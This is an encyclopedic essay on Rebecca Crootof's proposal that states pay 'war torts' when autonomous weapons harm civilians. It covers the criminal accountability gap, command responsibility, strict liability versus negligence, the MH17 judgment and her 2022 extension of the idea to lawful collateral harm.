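# War torts: Rebecca Crootof's proposal for state liability when autonomous weapons harm civilians

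## Why no one may be criminally liable for what an autonomous weapon does

An autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets by itself, using information it gathers and limits that people programmed in advance. When such a weapon kills civilians whom nobody meant to harm, a criminal court may have no one to convict. The American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed that the state should pay for these wrongs, which she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) starts from two imagined cases. In the first, a patrol system armed with torpedoes and assigned to attack enemy warships in a set area sinks a cruise ship, killing everyone aboard. In the second, a land system that guards troops enters a remote village and kills all the inhabitants it meets. Both acts look like war crimes, but no person intended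 them or took a reckless risk.

Rebecca Crootof's profile at the University of Richmond School of Law lists three articles on war torts. The 2016 article concerns serious violations of the laws of war, with autonomous weapons as the test case, and would make the state pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. A second article, published in 2022 under the same short title, extends the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from attacks that broke no law. *Implementing War Torts* (2023) describes how such a system might work. The 2016 proposal rests on an argument about criminal law, and understanding that argument requires a few legal terms.

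### The law in outline

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how armed forces may fight and whom they must spare. Its principle of distinction forbids attacks that do not distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian property. Its principle of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An attacker can therefore lawfully launch an attack that it knows will kill civilians. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), argues that machines will have difficulty applying both principles, because distinction requires reliable recognition in real time and proportionality requires a judgement of context that preset metrics do not capture.

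A war crime is a serious violation of this body of law for which a court can punish an individual. A separate set of rules, the law of state responsibility, requires a state that breaches an international obligation to make full reparation for the injury caused by the breach. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) treats the rules on war crimes and state responsibility as the central frameworks for unlawful acts involving autonomous weapons.

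In earlier centuries, with few exceptions, a state that broke the laws of war owed reparations to other states, and international law did not treat its soldiers as criminals. After the Nuremberg trials, international lawyers focused on prosecuting individuals. They built tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda and then the permanent International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty, the Rome Statute, took effect in 2002. No comparable system developed for claims against states over their conduct in war.

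Crootof thinks this was a loss, and she illustrates it with Henry Wirz, a Confederate captain in the American Civil War who was hanged for the deaths of Union prisoners in his camp. Wirz said he had not set the rations or caused the overcrowding. If that was true, she argues, his conviction was unjust and the Confederacy should have paid reparations. If he also tortured prisoners for pleasure, he deserved his conviction, but the Confederacy would still have owed reparations for the state of the camp.

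### The argument for a gap

Crootof argues that complex weapons will sometimes do things no one predicted, and that in war some of these accidents will be serious violations of the law. A war crime requires wilfulness, which she takes to mean intent or recklessness. If nobody acted wilfully, no programmer, manufacturer, operator or commander is directly guilty. In her view, command responsibility, the doctrine that punishes superiors for failing to stop their subordinates' crimes, does not apply either.

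Writers on the subject define autonomous weapons differently. Crootof counts any weapon that can choose and attack targets on its own, even if its crew normally supervises it. By that definition, autonomous weapons already existed in 2016. At least thirty navies had ship defences like the American Aegis and Phalanx systems. Israel's Harpy destroyed radars that matched its program, and the person who launched it did not know which ones it would hit. Crootof leaves out remotely piloted drones, because a person picks the target, and simple landmines, because they only react to a trigger. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic, covers "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those without meaningful human control, which it describes as future weapons. So when Crootof and Human Rights Watch disagree about a ban, they are partly talking about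 different weapons.

The claim about accidents comes from the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another will eventually fail. Crootof takes the theory from the defence analyst Paul Scharre and gives reasons to expect such failures in autonomous weapons. Programs run to millions of lines of code that no single programmer knows in full, neural networks produce results that their designers cannot always explain, and in war an enemy is trying to make the system fail. Even industries that took safety seriously had accidents such as Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

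That is a persuasive case that accidents will happen, but the theory doesn't predict how often, and how many of them kill civilians depends on where armies put the weapons. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found that militaries used them mainly for defence, in fixed positions and simple surroundings such as the open sea, and mostly against incoming munitions. Their use has since changed. Mako describes armed drones such as the Turkish Kargu-2, which circle over an area and attack once preset conditions are met, and notes that most technologies of this kind have already been used in combat.

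The law on wilfulness is less settled than Crootof's summary suggests. She relies on the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose commentary on the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions counts recklessness as wilful conduct. Under that commentary, a reckless person is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The commentary excludes ordinary negligence, where someone does not think about the consequences. Crootof then reads Article 30 of the Rome Statute as extending the same standard to every war crime before the International Criminal Court.

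The wording of Article 30 of the Rome Statute seems to exclude recklessness. It requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule provides otherwise, and a person intends a consequence only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Someone who accepts a one-in-twenty chance of disaster is not aware that disaster will occur. Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, also reads the article as excluding recklessness and cites the International Criminal Court's *Katanga* case. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, describes war crimes in the conduct of hostilities as requiring direct intent, though she expects courts to move towards tests of knowledge and risk. If they are right, the gap at the International Criminal Court is wider than Crootof claims, because some reckless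 people would also escape liability there. Other courts could still convict them by applying the broader meaning of "wilful".

### Easy cases and the hard case

Crootof considers criminal liability clear in some cases involving autonomous weapons. A programmer who builds one to kill civilians is guilty of a war crime. So is an officer who recklessly sends a weapon that cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets into a city, or a commander who learns that a weapon is about to commit a violation and lets it happen. The hard case is a serious violation by an autonomous weapon where no person acted intentionally or recklessly. Whether a court likens the weapon to a missile or to a rogue soldier, the user's guilt depends on the user's own state of mind. The weapon itself has no intent, and punishing it would achieve nothing.

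How often no one is criminally liable depends on how much it takes to be reckless. If accidents are inevitable, it is harder to argue that no one was reckless, because a commander who fields the weapon knows that an accident may happen, and the Red Cross definition of recklessness seems to require little more. *The Start Button Problem* (2025), a philosophical paper, similarly argues that the commander is morally open to blame for choosing to switch on a weapon that could foreseeably err.

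Crootof addresses a related point when she discusses what commanders ought to know. Every officer knows that soldiers sometimes commit crimes, but the law does not treat this general knowledge as a warning about any particular soldier. The comparison works well for a weapon that nearly always behaves as expected. A definition of recklessness that ignored the size of a risk and the reasons for taking it would make much lawful warfare criminal, so Bo refers to operators who incur "known and unjustifiable risks". But the comparison applies only to an officer who has no specific reason to doubt the weapon. An army that fields a model unchanged after seeing it mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles in trials has such a reason, which makes criminal liability less difficult to establish.

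Kwik (2026), in *I Plead Ignorance*, gives a reason to doubt that the hard case will become rarer as armies learn how their weapons fail. He models a user who hears of an earlier incident with civilian casualties and must decide whether to look into it. Because modern AI fails in unintuitive ways, the user can remain ignorant of the risk even after that incident, and ignorance is a defence. Kwik concludes that the law gives users an incentive to neglect their duties to monitor weapons and study past attacks.

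### Commanders and human control

A commander can also be guilty through inaction. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable for failing to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime if the superior has effective control over the subordinate and knows or has reason to know of the crime. According to Crootof, tribunals tend to require something like gross negligence. This is a lower mental threshold than wilfulness, so the doctrine appears to avoid the wilfulness requirement.

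Crootof finds an obstacle in nearly every element of command responsibility. A weapon cannot act wilfully, so it cannot commit a crime for which a superior could be held responsible. The superior must also have effective control, meaning the power to prevent and punish crimes. But nobody can punish a machine, and a system that reacts faster than a person may finish its attack before its supervisor understands what is happening. For the knowledge element, the Yugoslavia tribunal required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. Crootof quotes Human Rights Watch, which asks what would count as such information. One robot's unlawful attack might put commanders on notice about that robot alone, every robot of the same model, or every robot running the same software.

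Recent writers disagree about the knowledge element. The Rome Statute's Article 28 covers military commanders who "should have known", and Mako believes it could apply to a commander who deploys a weapon with foreseeable and serious defects in its targeting algorithms. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls this reading tempting but rejects it, because a weapon acting at machine speed may produce no information that warns the commander before the harm occurs. That objection holds when a sound weapon fails once without warning, but if tests have exposed a defect, the commander could have found out about it, as Mako's reading requires.

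Even a commander who should have known about a crime is liable only if a subordinate committed it. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want courts to meet this requirement by recognising AI systems as "digital subordinates". They write mainly about software that recommends targets to human officers, such as the Israeli army's Lavender and Gospel, and they would extend liability to developers, operators and the officials who buy the systems. They also propose to treat as accessories those who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. The accessory rule would mostly cover people who already know they are running a risk, and these are among Crootof's easy cases or close to them. The "digital subordinate" proposal goes further, but calling software a subordinate does not give it intent, so a court that convicted a commander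 on this basis would in effect be dropping the requirement of an underlying crime.

Many states and campaigners look instead to "meaningful human control", the principle that a person must keep real influence over each use of force. They reason that if someone always controls the weapon, someone will always be accountable. Crootof replies that knowing who controlled the weapon does not make that person guilty. A well-trained, well-informed operator may use a thoroughly tested weapon that still hits the wrong target. Zamani values human control as a requirement for how armies organise their operations but, like Crootof, denies that it can replace legal doctrine.

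People who share decisions with machines may also defer to them despite contrary evidence. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose Aegis system marked an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet in 1988. The crew had data that contradicted the icon, but they deferred to the machine and shot the plane down, killing 290 civilians. She maintains in the article her 2016 view that no one is or should be criminally liable if no one acts wilfully. A rule of human control may well prevent some accidents, but it does not resolve whether anyone is guilty when one still happens.

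### Human soldiers also make mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer who favours the use of autonomous weapons, accepts that such accidents go unpunished but argues that accidents involving human soldiers do too. As Bo reports his argument, Heller (2023) points out that a soldier commits no war crime by attacking a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller concludes that a gap in criminal liability created by autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave. He expects it to be smaller because he expects the machines to misidentify fewer targets.

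Bo agrees that the gap exists today but objects to treating it as inevitable. She also doubts the comparison, because nobody has agreed on how accurate such a weapon must be, good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and most systems combine people and software so closely that their errors cannot be told apart. She notes that, as of 2025, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system, so any account of how judges would rule is a prediction.

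Heller's objection leaves Crootof's legal conclusion intact, because in the hard case there is still no one who has committed a crime. But it does count against her description of autonomous weapons as "uniquely unpredictable", and so against giving them a separate liability regime. Crootof herself moved in this direction in her 2022 article, which extends war torts to all weapons. She writes there, in a line Bo quotes, that the law of armed conflict "has a built-in accountability gap".

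### Bans, discipline and criminal negligence

Some writers conclude from this gap that states should give up autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies should not develop or use them because no one can fairly be held responsible for what they do. Human Rights Watch reaches the same conclusion from the purposes of punishment, arguing that victims are entitled to a system that deters future harm and condemns the guilty. Civil suits would not provide such a system, because American law shields the military and its contractors from most claims over combat. A no-fault compensation fund would not either, because it would pay victims without holding anyone accountable.

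Crootof agrees with Sparrow that convicting someone in the hard case would be wrong, but she rejects the inference he draws from this, because the lawfulness of a weapon has never depended on whether a court could punish somebody for its effects. She adds that the weapons are too useful for a ban to succeed and may prove more humane than soldiers, who act from fear, fatigue and anger. Her prediction about a ban has been partly right. In 2016 she counted 14 supporters of a ban, none of them in her view a leading military power. By 2026, Mako reports, more than 120 countries backed a new treaty, while the United States, China and Russia resisted binding limits. The demand for retribution conflicts with the definition of the hard case, in which no one deserves to be punished. The demand for deterrence is harder to dismiss, since a state that expects no consequences has less reason to test its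 weapons well.

Dickinson would rely more on the armed forces' own inquiries, disciplinary sanctions and changes of procedure. None of these requires proof of criminal intent, and an inquiry can correct a faulty process as well as penalise a person. But she admits that this approach depends on the military bureaucracy's willingness to investigate itself.

The remaining proposal, which Crootof takes the most trouble to refute, is to make negligence a war crime. Negligence is a failure to take the care a reasonable actor would take. A person who controls an autonomous weapon and has reason to know that it is prone to violations would commit a crime by not taking reasonable measures against them. The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has suggested a variant, "procurement responsibility", which would make the military and civilian officials who acquire a weapon answer for objectively foreseeable failures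 in its legal review and testing. It has the advantage of targeting people who may know far more about the weapon's faults than the officer who switches it on. Crootof regards it as criminal negligence under another name, and Corn's test of objective foreseeability supports her reading.

Criminal liability for negligence in war has precedents. A German court at Leipzig convicted a captain in 1921 of causing death through culpable negligence, and Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes. Crootof objects, first, that negligence does not suit criminal law. Criminal law prohibits acts outright, whereas negligence depends on whether the burden of a further precaution would have outweighed the harm it prevented. Fatal accidents are also common in war, and if every careless one were a crime for which superiors were also liable, every commander would be a war criminal.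 Prosecutors would then choose defendants for political reasons or bring no cases at all. She also doubts that the rule could be limited to autonomous weapons, because an equally careless use of an ordinary missile would deserve the same treatment. Finally, she thinks it unjust to convict people for what an unpredictable machine did.

These objections are strongest against a rule that punishes any lapse. By Crootof's own account, tribunals already judge commanders by a standard close to gross negligence, and American military law punishes culpably negligent killing. International criminal law has survived the tribunals' standard, although she notes that command responsibility is among its more controversial doctrines. A crime limited to gross failures of testing or supervision might do less damage than she predicts, and it would cover some officials who escape liability under present law.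 It would not cover a commander who tested the weapon properly, trained its crew and chose a sensible place to use it, but whose weapon destroyed a village anyway. Crootof proposes state liability for such cases.

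## The 2016 proposal: states pay for violations by their autonomous weapons

In her 2016 article, Crootof defines a war tort as a serious violation of international humanitarian law that gives rise to state responsibility. The same act can also be a war crime. If an officer programs an autonomous weapon system to kill civilians, the officer is guilty of a war crime and the state owes reparation for a war tort. If the weapon commits a serious violation and no person is guilty of a crime, the state still owes reparation for the war tort.

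This definition leaves out lawful harm. An attack that kills civilians but satisfies the principle of proportionality is not a war tort in the 2016 sense. Crootof does quote with approval the legal scholar Michael Reisman, who argued in 1997 that states should compensate civilians for collateral damage whether or not the attack broke the law. She is troubled that civilians bear the losses from lawful attacks, but she suggests that states might consider compensating them later, if a first scheme for autonomous weapons works.

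### Why she wants a separate word

International law already calls what Crootof describes an "internationally wrongful act," meaning any breach of an international obligation by a state, from a broken trade agreement to a massacre. Outside legal writing, people rarely use the phrase and tend to call every serious violation a war crime. Crootof objects that this habit implies a guilty person behind every violation, so when there isn't one, people overlook the violation and the state's duty to make reparations for it.

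The word "tort" also implies a different view of harm from that of criminal law, which prohibits acts and blames those who commit them. Tort law mostly governs activities that society wants to keep although they injure people. On the economic view of tort, whoever runs the activity pays for its accidents, and so has a reason to prevent those that cost less to prevent than to compensate. On the corrective justice view, a person who breaches a duty not to injure others must repair the loss, whether or not they deserve moral blame. Crootof draws on both views. She compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many strangers without anyone intending it and led courts to develop modern tort law.

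She also hopes that a less accusatory word would make states more willing to pay. Her example is Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles, in which Germany accepted responsibility for the losses of the First World War. Germans called it the "war guilt clause" and took it as a national humiliation, although two writers in 1926 read it as closer to a driver's promise to pay for an accident. The example supports her point only partly, since a milder word would not have reduced what Germany owed.

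### How a state becomes liable

In the first of Crootof's imagined cases, a navy's patrol system sinks a cruise ship. The families must first establish a serious violation of international humanitarian law. Crootof admits that "serious" is vague and expects state practice to define it, as happened with war crimes. The Red Cross treats a violation as serious if it endangers protected people or objects or breaches important values. The sinking would meet that test if it was a violation.

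The next step is attribution, which means legally treating the sinking as the state's own act. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility that courts and governments regularly cite as the customary rules. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, is the conduct of the state. Crootof concludes that an autonomous weapon's acts count as the acts of the state that fields it, whether we compare the weapon to a missile or to a soldier.

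Recent work mostly supports Crootof. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, reach the same result for software that selects its own targets in computer networks. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* argues that some scholars apply the wrong rule when they say a state is responsible for a fully autonomous machine only if it has direct and effective control over what the machine does. Article 8 requires direction or control, but it concerns private groups that act for a state. Under the International Court of Justice's test for such groups, a state can finance and equip a group, and even select its targets, without becoming responsible for a particular operation. A navy is an organ of the state, so the test does not apply to its ships. The problem would return if a state gave autonomous weapons to a militia, because the test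 would then apply.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also thinks the state is responsible, but for a different reason. International law has no general rule that makes a state responsible for its objects, only special regimes for things such as satellites, so she attributes to the state the commander's decision to use the weapon. A drawback not apparent in Crootof's shorter argument is that the state is then responsible only if the commander breached the law, and the commander may face disciplinary or criminal charges for the breach. Pacholska finds this unfair when a complex, properly reviewed weapon malfunctions even though the commander used it in conditions like those of its tests. For future weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation, she suggests treating the machine itself as an agent of the state, which no state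 or court has yet done.

Once the sinking is a violation attributable to the state, the state must make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation where possible and paying compensation where it is not. Reparation can also include "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology. The state's only defence would be that the victim contributed to the harm. Crootof would require the state to prove that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk. A captain who deliberately sailed into a combat zone might lose a claim on this ground, but passengers who knew nothing about it would not.

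Tort law could in principle make individuals pay instead. Crootof prefers the state because it can afford full compensation and decides which weapons to develop, buy and use.

### The case for strict liability

Crootof wants strict liability for autonomous weapons, though not necessarily for every war tort. The state would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Her first argument is that victims could almost never prove negligence. Someone who wields a sword intends to harm the person it strikes, and a crew that drops bombs at random over a town is reckless. With an autonomous weapon, however, the fault might lie in the code, the manufacture, the testing or the decision to use it, or there might be no fault at all. Courts faced a similar problem with defective products, and many responded by making manufacturers liable without proof of fault.

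Tort law also applies strict liability to "ultra-hazardous" activities, which carry a risk of serious harm that even the greatest care cannot remove. Crootof thinks autonomous weapons fit this description because they are built to kill and no one can fully predict their behavior. A post on the legal blog Rethinking SLIC replies that their autonomy may make them safer than ordinary weapons. Even if it does, they could still be dangerous enough to count as ultra-hazardous. However, a state that paid for every unlawful accident caused by a machine, but only for careless ones caused by soldiers, would have a financial reason to send soldiers even where the soldiers made more mistakes.

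Crootof's strongest argument for strict liability is that it affects how often a state uses the weapon. Under a negligence rule, a state that takes reasonable care pays nothing, even if it had little reason to use the weapon. Under strict liability, it also pays for the accidents that care does not prevent, so it must consider whether the mission is worth running. The state, rather than the victims, controls both how much care it takes and whether it uses the weapon.

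A hypothetical mission is worth $30,000 to the state and is expected to cause $50,000 of civilian harm, all of it from possible violations. A $20,000 precaution would halve the expected harm.

| What the state does | Its cost under negligence | Its cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the mission without the precaution | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Runs the mission with the precaution | $20,000 | $45,000 |
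| Does not run the mission | $0 | $0 |

The precaution costs $20,000 and prevents $25,000 of harm, so a reasonable actor would take it. Under negligence, a state that takes it owes nothing for the remaining $25,000 of harm. The mission is worth $30,000 to the state, so it goes ahead, and civilians bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, the state pays for both the precaution and the remaining harm. The cheapest way to run the mission then costs $45,000, more than it is worth, so the state does not run it. If the mission were worth $60,000, the state would run it with the precaution under either rule, but only strict liability would compensate the victims.

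The example assumes that governments weigh damages as a firm would, which is disputable, and that someone can put a price on a military objective. It also includes only harm from violations, because the 2016 proposal doesn't make the state pay for any other harm.

### When a mistaken attack breaks no law

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack on civilians breaches the principle of distinction if the attacker honestly and reasonably mistook them for a military target. The hard case may therefore not involve a violation, although everything so far has assumed that it does.

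Pacholska describes two positions on whether such a mistake is still a breach. Those who think it is point to the first of the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armies to direct attacks only against military objectives and does not mention what the attacker believed. They add that the drafters included a mental element where they wanted one, in the list of grave breaches. Those who disagree argue that to "direct" an attack against civilians already implies some intent, which an honest and reasonable mistake removes.

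She sides with the second view, though she concedes that the authority for it is modest. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies ever to rule on states' liability for violations of the laws of war, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. But it found no evidence that Eritrea meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In a 2017 case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the English High Court described the principle of distinction as prohibiting intentional attacks on civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also officially interpret the rule as requiring intent.

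This evidence makes her view defensible but does not establish it. Shells often damage buildings near their target that no one mistook for the target, so the Commission's award is weak evidence about mistakes. The High Court's remark may not have been necessary to its decision. The legal literature is also unsettled. Hernández Páez (2024) writes in *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* that the implications of such mistakes for state responsibility are not yet fully worked out, and Dill (2019), in *Do attackers have a legal duty of care?*, considers it contestable whether the laws of war impose a duty of care on attackers at all.

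Pacholska tests her view on an imagined military base with an automated defence system. Villagers fleeing an attack approach after dark, carrying machetes to protect themselves, and the system marks them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they confirm the threat, and the commander orders the system to fire. She argues that if no other check was feasible, the state has broken no law and owes nothing, whether the error came from the software or the sentries. In the other version, the system fires without a human check, although one was feasible, so the state has breached both its duty to take precautions and the principle of distinction.

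### What the MH17 judgment decides

Crootof opened her article with two imagined disasters and a real one. In July 2014 a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. She asked who could have been held accountable if an autonomous weapon had fired it. A human crew fired the missile, but the case has since led a court to consider a state's responsibility for a mistaken attack.

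The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), accepted that the crew most likely believed they were firing at a military aircraft. It left open whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the principle of distinction, because nothing showed that this mistake had been reasonable. The launcher came from a Buk air-defence system and was operating without the system's other vehicles, so it could recognise only its own side's military aircraft and classed everything else, including airliners, as a foe. Russia gave no evidence that anyone had made further checks, and the court inferred that no one had. It held that the launch was an indiscriminate attack, in breach of the duties of distinction and precaution, and that Russia had violated the passengers' right to life.

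The downing of MH17 fits the 2016 definition of a war tort well. The European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible without deciding whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, since the acts of both were attributable to Russia. The court made no finding about war crimes, which are outside its powers according to its *Q&A* (2025) on the judgment. A Dutch criminal court had already convicted three men for their part in deploying the launcher, so the same event led to both individual punishment and state responsibility.

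The judgment also weakens Crootof's argument that fault is nearly impossible to prove. Only Russia knew what the crew had done to identify the target, and the judges drew their conclusions from its silence. A claimant may not need to identify the software fault if a court can presume that a state failed to take care when it offers no explanation. It would be harder to presume this of a state that took part in the case and produced thorough test records.

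The hard case involves that second kind of state. The Buk launcher resembles the weapon in one of Crootof's easy cases, where an officer deploys a weapon that cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Suppose instead that the navy's patrol system could normally distinguish a warship from a cruise ship, that the navy had tested it thoroughly, and that no further check was feasible. If a reasonable mistake is not a violation, the families have no claim under the 2016 definition. Calling the sinking a malfunction would not help them either. Pacholska notes that the law usually excuses a simple mechanical failure as *force majeure*, an event beyond the state's control, though she warns against treating every failure of military AI this way.

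On this reading, strict liability loses most of its point. It differs from negligence only when the state has taken reasonable care, but a state that took every feasible precaution would have committed no violation, so it would not be liable. In the numerical example, a state that bought the precaution and could do nothing more would owe nothing for the remaining harm, and it would run the mission just as it would under negligence. The proposal would still cover accidents caused by carelessness short of recklessness, like the second version of the incident at the base. Those cases are important because criminal law mostly doesn't cover them, but the proposal would not cover the faultless accidents for which Crootof wants states to pay.

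It is easier to hold a state responsible for repeated accidents. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) used the American military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties to show that errors were far more common than officials acknowledged. Many came from a system that did little to learn from them. The article argues for greater emphasis on states' legal obligation to correct such systems, and it raises but does not answer the question of whether the same duty applies to military AI. If it does, a navy that kept using the same software after one sinking could hardly call the next a reasonable mistake, though the duty would not help the first ship's passengers.

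### What the proposal adds to existing law

Crootof writes that holding states accountable requires only a clarification of existing law. The post on Rethinking SLIC similarly describes state responsibility as already strict, since any breach makes the state responsible, whatever its officials knew or intended. Both are right about what follows from a breach, but whether a state has breached a rule may depend on what someone believed or how carefully they acted.

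How much the proposal adds therefore depends on whether reasonable mistakes are lawful, which is unsettled. If every attack on civilians breaches the principle of distinction, states already owe reparation for the cruise ship. The war tort then adds a clearer name, a defence with a fixed burden of proof and perhaps, in time, somewhere to bring a claim. If reasonable mistakes are lawful, clarifying existing law is not enough, and states would have to agree on a new rule. A treaty could require a state to pay whenever its autonomous weapon attacks people or objects that were not lawful targets, whatever anyone believed and whether or not the weapon malfunctioned.

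Nayak and colleagues have drafted a clause for autonomous cyber weapons that makes the state responsible even if no human took part in choosing the target. But it excuses a state that can show both that the system scored above a set threshold for human control and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. A well-supervised weapon that does something its programmers never allowed is close to Crootof's hard case, so a treaty on physical weapons with the same exception would excuse states from responsibility for many of the accidents her proposal was meant to cover.

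## The 2022 proposal: states pay for lawful harm as well

In 2022 Crootof extended her proposal to civilians who die because they were near a lawful target. A treaty that made states pay only for mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons would provide nothing for their deaths. In her wider definition, a war tort is any act in armed conflict, lawful or unlawful, that harms civilians, and the state would have to pay for it whatever weapon it used.

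Crootof also changed her account of the gap in the law. In 2016 she worried about serious violations by autonomous weapons for which no person was criminally liable. In 2022 she finds the gap in the laws of war, which give injured civilians no individual remedy. They also make nobody liable for unintended, lawful harm, however many civilians suffer it. Hathaway and Squires (2026), in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, say the same rule is still in force.

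Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, describes a hypothetical case in which Lieutenant Smith's platoon paralyses a woman during an action in a foreign country. She lived where the fighting took place but had no part in it. If the platoon kept to the laws of war, its state owes her nothing.

The law leaves the loss with her because it does not prohibit all harm to civilians. Yaël Ronen, in *Avoid or compensate?* (2009), points out that an army can be sure of harming no civilians only if it never attacks. A complete prohibition would force it either to stop fighting, which Ronen considers unrealistic, or to break the law despite its best efforts, which she considers unfair. The law instead requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Ronen likens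 these duties to the law of negligence, except that an officer may know for certain that a strike will kill bystanders and still be acting lawfully.

Others had proposed paying for lawful harm before Crootof did. Reisman argued for it in 1997, after Israeli shells hit a United Nations compound at Qana in Lebanon where civilians were sheltering. He also wanted states to pay a further sum as a penalty for violations. Ronen examined a similar duty, which she called "quasi-strict liability" because the state would pay without fault and without having committed an international wrong. She was more cautious than Reisman, concluding that even if a moral commitment to victims justified the rule, it would need adjusting because of its practical effects.

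### Three cases under both definitions

In the table, the autonomous weapon's attack is a serious violation that no one intended or recklessly risked, and the strike on the depot satisfies the principle of proportionality.

| Event | War crime | Breach that makes the state responsible | War tort (2016 sense) | War tort (2022 sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers deliberately massacre villagers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
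| An autonomous weapon kills a village's inhabitants by accident | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A proportionate strike on an arms depot kills five bystanders | No | No | No | Yes |

Under Crootof's 2016 scheme, strict liability meant that claimants did not have to prove carelessness, but they still had to prove a violation. Writers sometimes mistakenly attribute the wider definition to the 2016 article. In *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs*, for example, the tort scholar Haim Abraham (2019) says that the 2016 scheme would make a state pay for harm from autonomous weapons without proof of a serious violation.

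The wider definition removes that requirement, which may matter more to victims of autonomous weapons than including the depot. Under the 2016 definition, the families of the cruise ship's passengers could lose because an honest and reasonable mistake may not be a violation at all. Under the 2022 definition, they would have to show that the state's patrol system sank the ship in an armed conflict and that they suffered harm. They would not need to prove a violation or know what the navy's officers believed or checked. Abraham, in *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023), reports that Crootof counts this as an advantage because it would avoid many disputes about facts and law.

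The 2016 proposal gave states a financial reason to send soldiers instead of more accurate machines. Covering every weapon also removes that reason, if the same standard of liability applies to soldiers and machines.

### Strict liability or negligence

Crootof left the standard of liability open in 2022. According to Abraham, she describes strict liability as better for claimants and a rule of reasonable care as better for states, and thinks international law could use each in different settings.

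A negligence standard would undo much of what the wider definition gains. A navy that had tested its patrol system as thoroughly as it could would have taken reasonable care, so the families would lose again. The families of the five bystanders at the depot would usually lose too, because an army that has taken every feasible precaution has already done roughly what a negligence rule would require. A court could demand more, for instance that soldiers accept greater danger to themselves to spare civilians, but it would then be treating as careless conduct that the laws of war accept as careful. Strict liability is therefore the only standard that reliably covers lawful harm. Crootof returns to the choice between the two standards in *Implementing War Torts* (2023), where she sets out the elements of a claim.

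### Why a state might pay for what it may do

Crootof points out that domestic tort law often makes people pay for harm caused by lawful acts. People may own a dog, build a reservoir, put on a fireworks show or sell a product, and they may still have to compensate someone who gets hurt. Abraham reads the comparison as a way to make those who would exempt war argue for the exemption.

Reisman's comparisons are closer to war because they include governments' use of force. French courts have recognised some forms of state liability without fault since 1895. In 1951 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that bystanders injured in a police operation can recover damages even if the police did nothing wrong, while the people the operation is aimed at can recover only if the police acted wrongfully. German law similarly compensates people who have had to make an extraordinary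 sacrifice for the public good. In both countries the reasoning is that one unlucky person should not have to bear the harm from a lawful action that benefits everyone.

Reisman thinks this reasoning applies even more strongly to a foreign civilian, who suffers the injury and gets none of the benefit. That doesn't quite follow, because the French rule rests on the principle that citizens should share public burdens equally, and the woman whom Lieutenant Smith's platoon paralysed is not a citizen of the state that would pay her.

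Reisman's better argument concerns risk. A pilot who flies low sees the target clearly and is less likely to hit civilians, but is easier to shoot down. Reisman argues that a state that protects its crews by flying high shifts the danger onto civilians and should pay for the resulting injuries, though he does not say the law should make pilots fly low. He expects democracies to do this most in wars that their voters do not see as a matter of survival, because those voters will not accept heavy losses among their troops. An autonomous weapon can take the crew out of danger altogether, but whether it also makes civilians less safe depends on how well it identifies its targets.

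### Abraham's objection

Abraham also wants states to compensate civilians, but only for losses caused by breaches of the laws of war. In his 2023 article he argues that Crootof confuses harms with wrongs. If he puts a lavender plant outside his window without securing it and it falls on a passer-by, he has wronged her, because he took an unreasonable risk with her safety. If instead she has a severe allergy and goes into shock from walking near the plant, he has harmed her but not wronged her, and she would generally get no compensation under tort law. He explains the dog owner's liability in the same way. Owning the dog was permissible, but the owner pays for the bite because it was a wrong.

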